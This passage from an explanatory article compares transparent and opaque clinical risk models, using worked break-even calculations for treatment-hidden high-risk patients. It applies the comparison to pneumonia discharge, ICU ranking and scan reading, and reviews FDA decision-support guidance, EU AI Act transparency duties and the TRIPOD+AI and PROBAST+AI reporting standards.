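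The records also contain m hidden high-risk patients, who survived only because the hospital treated them. The transparent model flags 80% of these patients because the modellers have repaired it. The opaque model has learned that such patients do well, and it flags 10%. Its advantage, in high-risk patients found, is

(840 + 0.1m) − (800 + 0.8m) = 40 − 0.7m

| Hidden patients (m) | Transparent model finds | Opaque model finds | Opaque model's advantage |
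|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 840 | 40 |
| 20 | 816 | 842 | 26 |
| 57 | 846 | 846 | 0 |
| 100 | 880 | 850 | −30 |
| 200 | 960 | 860 | −100 |

The opaque model is worse once m exceeds 57, or about 5% of all the high-risk patients. More generally,

break-even m = lead among visible patients / (share of hidden patients the transparent model flags − share the opaque model flags)

Changing one figure at a time shows what the result depends on.

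| Change to the example | Break-even m |
|---|---|
| No change | 57 |
| The opaque model leads by 10 visible patients | 14 |
| The opaque model leads by 100 visible patients | 143 |
| The repaired model flags only 50% of hidden patients | 100 |
| The opaque model flags 60% of hidden patients | 200 |
| Nobody repairs the transparent model, so it also flags 10% | None |

In the last row, the opaque model stays 40 patients ahead however large m is, because a transparent model has no advantage here if nobody reads and repairs it.

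### When some errors do more harm than others

Net benefit takes account of needless admissions as well, but in this example they do not move the break-even point. Both models flag 3,000 patients, so a model that finds d more high-risk patients also makes d fewer needless admissions. At a threshold of t, it gains

d + d × t / (1 − t) = d / (1 − t)

which is positive whenever d is.

The threshold matters if the models flag different numbers of patients. Suppose the transparent model finds the same high-risk patients as before but flags 90 more people needlessly. The opaque model's advantage becomes (40 − 0.7m + 90t) / (1 − t), so the break-even m rises to 70 at a 10% threshold and to 83 at a 20% threshold.

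Net benefit also counts every high-risk patient equally, although admission helps some more than others. Many of the visible patients died in hospital, so flagging them would not change their outcome. Hidden patients are by definition those whom treatment saves. If prompt admission would save one in three of the visible patients and all of the hidden ones, the opaque model's lead of 40 amounts to about 13 lives saved, and the break-even m falls from 57 to 19.

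### Why the historical test cannot show m

Hidden patients survived, so the test counts them as people who did not need admission. Suppose m is 200. The test counts 2,200 needless admissions for the transparent model and 2,160 for the opaque model. But 160 of the transparent model's 2,200 were hidden patients, who did need admission, compared with 20 of the opaque model's 2,160. The true counts are 2,040 and 2,140, so the transparent model had 100 fewer needless admissions. The test would show the opaque model ahead by 40 whether m was 0 or 200.

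### Using the transparent model to limit m

A transparent model fitted to the same records can help the hospital estimate how large m might be, even if it plans to deploy the opaque one. Reviewers mark each term that treatment may have pushed down. For each one, clinicians then name the highest untreated risk they consider credible, using trials or comparable untreated patients where they can. The number of hidden patients with that finding is at most

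number of patients × (highest credible untreated risk − observed risk)

Suppose 400 of the 10,000 patients have asthma. In the records 6% of them died, and clinicians think up to 25% might have died without treatment, so this group could include up to 400 × 0.19 = 76 hidden patients. Another 150 patients have very high creatinine. Their observed risk is 20% and their untreated risk could credibly be as high as 40%, so they could include up to 30 more. If no patient has both findings, the two groups together contribute between 0 and 106 to m.

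The break-even point of 57 falls inside that range, so the hospital cannot settle the choice from its records. If its only suspect group had been 100 patients with asthma, m would have been at most 19, and the opaque model would have stayed ahead by at least 27 patients. (With the extra weight for patients whom treatment saves, that case would be a tie.)

The modeller can also replace the assumed 80% and 10% with measurements by counting how many of the suspect patients each model flags. This assumes that each model flags the hidden patients in a group at the same rate as the rest of the group.

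Once the hospital has used the transparent model to find a group affected by a fault, it can protect those patients and still use the opaque model for predictions. It could admit everyone with asthma, whatever the opaque model predicts, if their untreated risk is above the threshold for admission. The opaque model would then keep most of its advantage in accuracy among visible patients, though the hospital would need some extra beds.

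### Where the limit fails

The calculation covers only the terms that reviewers mark, and they tend to mark effects that run in the wrong direction. If hospitals treated only half of the patients with asthma, the observed risk for asthma would be 15%, which would not stand out. At an untreated risk of 25%, the calculation would then miss 40 hidden patients among the 400 with asthma.

An additive model can also miss an effect that depends on a combination of findings. Suppose doctors treat patients aggressively only when they are all three of elderly, confused and short of oxygen. A large tree ensemble can learn to predict low risk for this combination. An additive model divides the effect among three curves, and each curve also describes thousands of other patients. Adding terms for pairs of findings will show the effect only faintly.

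The opaque model may use inputs that the transparent one lacks, such as clinical notes or thousands of diagnosis codes, and no curve will show what it has learned from them. Also, if doctors treated every patient in a group, the records contain no untreated patients from that group for comparison, so the "highest credible risk" is a guess.

Comparing the two models' predictions can show some of what the curves miss. The modeller lists the patients whom the transparent model flags and the opaque one does not, and a clinician reads a sample of their charts. If most of these patients survived after intensive treatment, the opaque model's low scores may reflect successful care rather than low risk. If most recovered with very little treatment, the low scores were probably right.

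### Conditions that favour each model

| Condition | Favours the transparent model | Favours the opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on treatment | Staff withhold care from patients with low predictions | Predictions do not affect care, or staff use them only to add care |
| Accuracy gap | About 0.01 AUC or less, or too small to outweigh the possible hidden patients | Large, even against a well-built additive model |
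| Type of data | A few dozen meaningful measurements | Images, or long and detailed histories |
| Chance of a trial | Nobody can run one | A trial has shown that this version helps patients |
| Recording | Habits differ between sites or change over time | Inputs are stable or come directly from machines |
| Reversibility of errors | Nobody will see the patient again soon | Staff will recheck the patient or confirm the result |

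The model's effect on treatment matters most, because patients whose risk it underestimates are harmed only if someone withholds the care that protected similar patients. A model used only to add care is therefore safer, although staff may start to watch unflagged patients less closely. If the AUCs are about equal and staff will act on the predictions, the hospital loses almost nothing by choosing the transparent model.

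A good trial can outweigh most of the other conditions, because it measures what happens to patients when staff use the model. But the trial has to cover a similar use. A trial of alerts that bring a nurse to the bedside is no evidence that patients with low scores can safely be sent home.

When a hospital changes how it records a variable, a modeller can correct the affected curve in a transparent model and see its effect. An opaque model usually needs retraining, which may alter predictions for patients whom the change did not affect.

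The conditions can conflict. A hospital might find that an opaque model trained on long patient histories has an AUC 0.05 higher than the transparent model's, but want to use it to decide which patients to discharge. The hospital could first use the model only to add care, such as an early follow-up call for discharged patients with high scores, and wait to use it for discharge decisions until a trial has tested that use.

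### Ranking intensive care units by mortality

A regulator comparing intensive care units divides each unit's actual deaths by the number the model predicts. No patient's care depends on the prediction, and observed risk is the right target, so hidden patients are not a problem. The choice between the two models depends mainly on how the units record patient data.

In an invented example, a unit has 90 deaths against a predicted 100, a ratio of 0.90. But 15 of the predicted deaths come from sedated patients whom staff recorded as having a GCS of 3. Without those 15, the ratio is 90/85, or 1.06, and the unit looks worse than average instead of better. If the prediction comes from a points score, the unit's own staff can discover this by recalculating it, and rival units can check the claim, whereas only someone with access to the software can rerun an opaque model.

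The transparent model is the better choice here. The accuracy gap on intensive care data is usually small, and a gain of 0.01 in AUC would improve the ranking less than correcting an error of 15 deaths. Whichever model the regulator uses should leave out predictors that the unit controls, such as whether staff started ventilation. Otherwise a unit that ventilates more patients would raise its own predicted deaths and appear safer.

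### Sending pneumonia patients home

Nearly every condition favours a transparent model for this decision. Staff withhold hospital care because of a low prediction, the data consist of a few dozen findings, and a patient who deteriorates at home may return too late. The opaque models that Caruana and colleagues tested on pneumonia records had no higher AUC than the additive model, so the break-even m is zero.

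The transparent model learned the same asthma pattern, so it is not safe to use without repair. The hospital should edit the suspect terms and use the model to recommend home care only for the kinds of patients doctors have often treated at home. For everyone else, the records contain too little evidence about what happens without admission.

### Reading scans

For a scan, the opaque model is usually the right choice, because no transparent model can work directly from pixels. Treatment is also less likely to distort the data when the model detects disease that is already present, because later treatment cannot change whether a tumour was there at the time of the scan. The records can still be wrong if nobody investigated the patients whose scans looked clear. If a network uses the scan to predict who will die within a year, the treatment that past patients received can distort its predictions,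 as it did for pneumonia.

Errors are also easier to catch, because a radiologist can look at the same image and a biopsy can confirm a suspected cancer before anyone operates. The main danger is that the network relies on features that show which hospital an image came from rather than on signs of disease, so buyers should ask for its accuracy at each hospital.

A hospital can also combine the two kinds of model. For example, a neural network can estimate the probability of fluid around the lung from a scan, and a transparent model can then use that probability, with its own risk curve, as one finding among others. Clinicians cannot see how the network reached its estimate, but they can see how much the estimate raised the patient's predicted risk, and discount it if they disagree.

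### US rules on decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance, dates from 29 January 2026. It is not legally binding, but it explains how the agency interprets a 2016 law that exempts some decision-support software. To be exempt, software must meet four criteria:

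1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
2. It works from medical information of the kind that clinicians discuss when they make decisions, or whose relevance to care well-accepted sources support.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

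A readable model makes the last criterion easier to meet, but the FDA does not require one. The agency mentions machine learning among the possible methods and applies the same standard to software of any complexity, including proprietary products. It recommends that developers identify the inputs and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. It also recommends that they describe the patients in the data, report the validation results, and point out missing or unexpected values for the patient being assessed.

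In one of the agency's examples, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using a model trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The program counts as a device because its maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, show whether the validation data were independent of the development data, or reveal which variables most influenced a recommendation. A points score would itself show the inputs and their influence, but its maker would still have to describe the data.

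When a decision is urgent, FDA treats the software as a device even if the model is readable. It reasons that a clinician without time to review a recommendation is likely to rely on it too heavily, or to miss a problem because the software gave no warning. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device whether it uses a three-item score or boosted trees. So is software that predicts in-hospital death from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care. But FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant from clinical characteristics and published evidence, if a clinician reviews the result.

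Under this guidance, software that reads scans is always a device. Software that compares intensive care units appears to fall outside the guidance, because the four criteria concern decisions about individual patients. A tool for deciding which pneumonia patients to send home is harder to classify. The agency exempts software that lists guideline-based test and treatment options for adults with pneumonia symptoms, if it meets the fourth criterion. But the agency regulates software that directs patients with acute back pain to a care pathway in emergencies, and a tool for discharging people from an emergency department could be closer to that. A hospital should ask the vendor how the product is classified and why.

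### The EU's transparency duties

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, including many medical ones, to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. A deployer is an organization that uses the system, such as a hospital. This requirement does not rule out opaque models, since a provider can help users interpret a result without making the whole calculation readable.

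The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could endanger health. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe the input data and the system's performance for particular groups of patients. A provider that knew its pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low risk because of the treatment such patients had received in the past would have to disclose the danger. If nobody had checked for this problem, the hospital might have to argue that the danger was foreseeable.

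The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties from 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Those laws include the medical device regulations, so the 2028 date will apply to most clinical prediction models that count as high-risk. But a model for deciding who goes home from an emergency department could face the 2027 date, because Annex III includes emergency patient triage.

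The delay may last longer for some products. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission must also specify, by August 2027, which duties it can limit where product law already gives equal protection. A hospital that buys a model before 2028 should therefore require the Article 13 information in its contract.

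Medical devices could also leave the main part of the Act. A European Commission proposal (2025) to reform the device rules would amend the list of product laws in Annex I, and RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that Parliament's committee largely kept the proposal. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the Act. Its members have a commercial interest in testing, but the concern is plausible because the Digital Omnibus has already moved machinery to a part of Annex I where few of the Act's provisions apply directly.

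### Reporting standards

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) helps a hospital judge the studies behind a prediction model by listing 27 items that a study should report when it develops or evaluates one. The list applies to both regression and machine learning, and it replaces the 2015 version. If a vendor cannot provide a report covering these items, the hospital does not have enough information to compare the vendor's model with another.

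A study can be completely reported and still be poor. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging a study's quality and risk of bias, with separate parts for model development and evaluation. Each part covers the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. Reviewers also judge whether the patients, predictors and outcome suit the intended use. At this step, a hospital can consider how the risk observed under usual care differs from the risk without treatment. A study of deaths under usual care may be poor evidence for deciding which patients to discharge, even if it is excellent evidence for ranking units.

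Neither standard covers which kind of model a hospital should choose. In *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026) point out that both standards concentrate on sound methods and bias, and they propose three further checks. Clinicians should confirm that a model's explanations make sense, modellers should repeat the explanations on resampled data to test their stability, and both groups should ask whether the most influential predictors have a plausible causal role. Zhang, Xu and Smith accept post-hoc explanations that pass these checks, but recommend keeping a transparent model as a benchmark when performance is comparable.

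Their example shows how much the check for plausible causes depends on the reviewer. An opaque model of *E. coli* infection, built from the records of 52,554 intensive care patients, had an AUC of 0.745, and sedative use was among its leading predictors. One reviewer could call that plausible because sedated patients often have catheters that let bacteria in. Another could suspect that sedation predicts infection mainly because staff test sedated patients more often. Zhang and colleagues warn that a SHAP value is not evidence of cause, so to decide between these explanations, a hospital would have to compare infection rates in sedated and unsedated patients who had the same tests.
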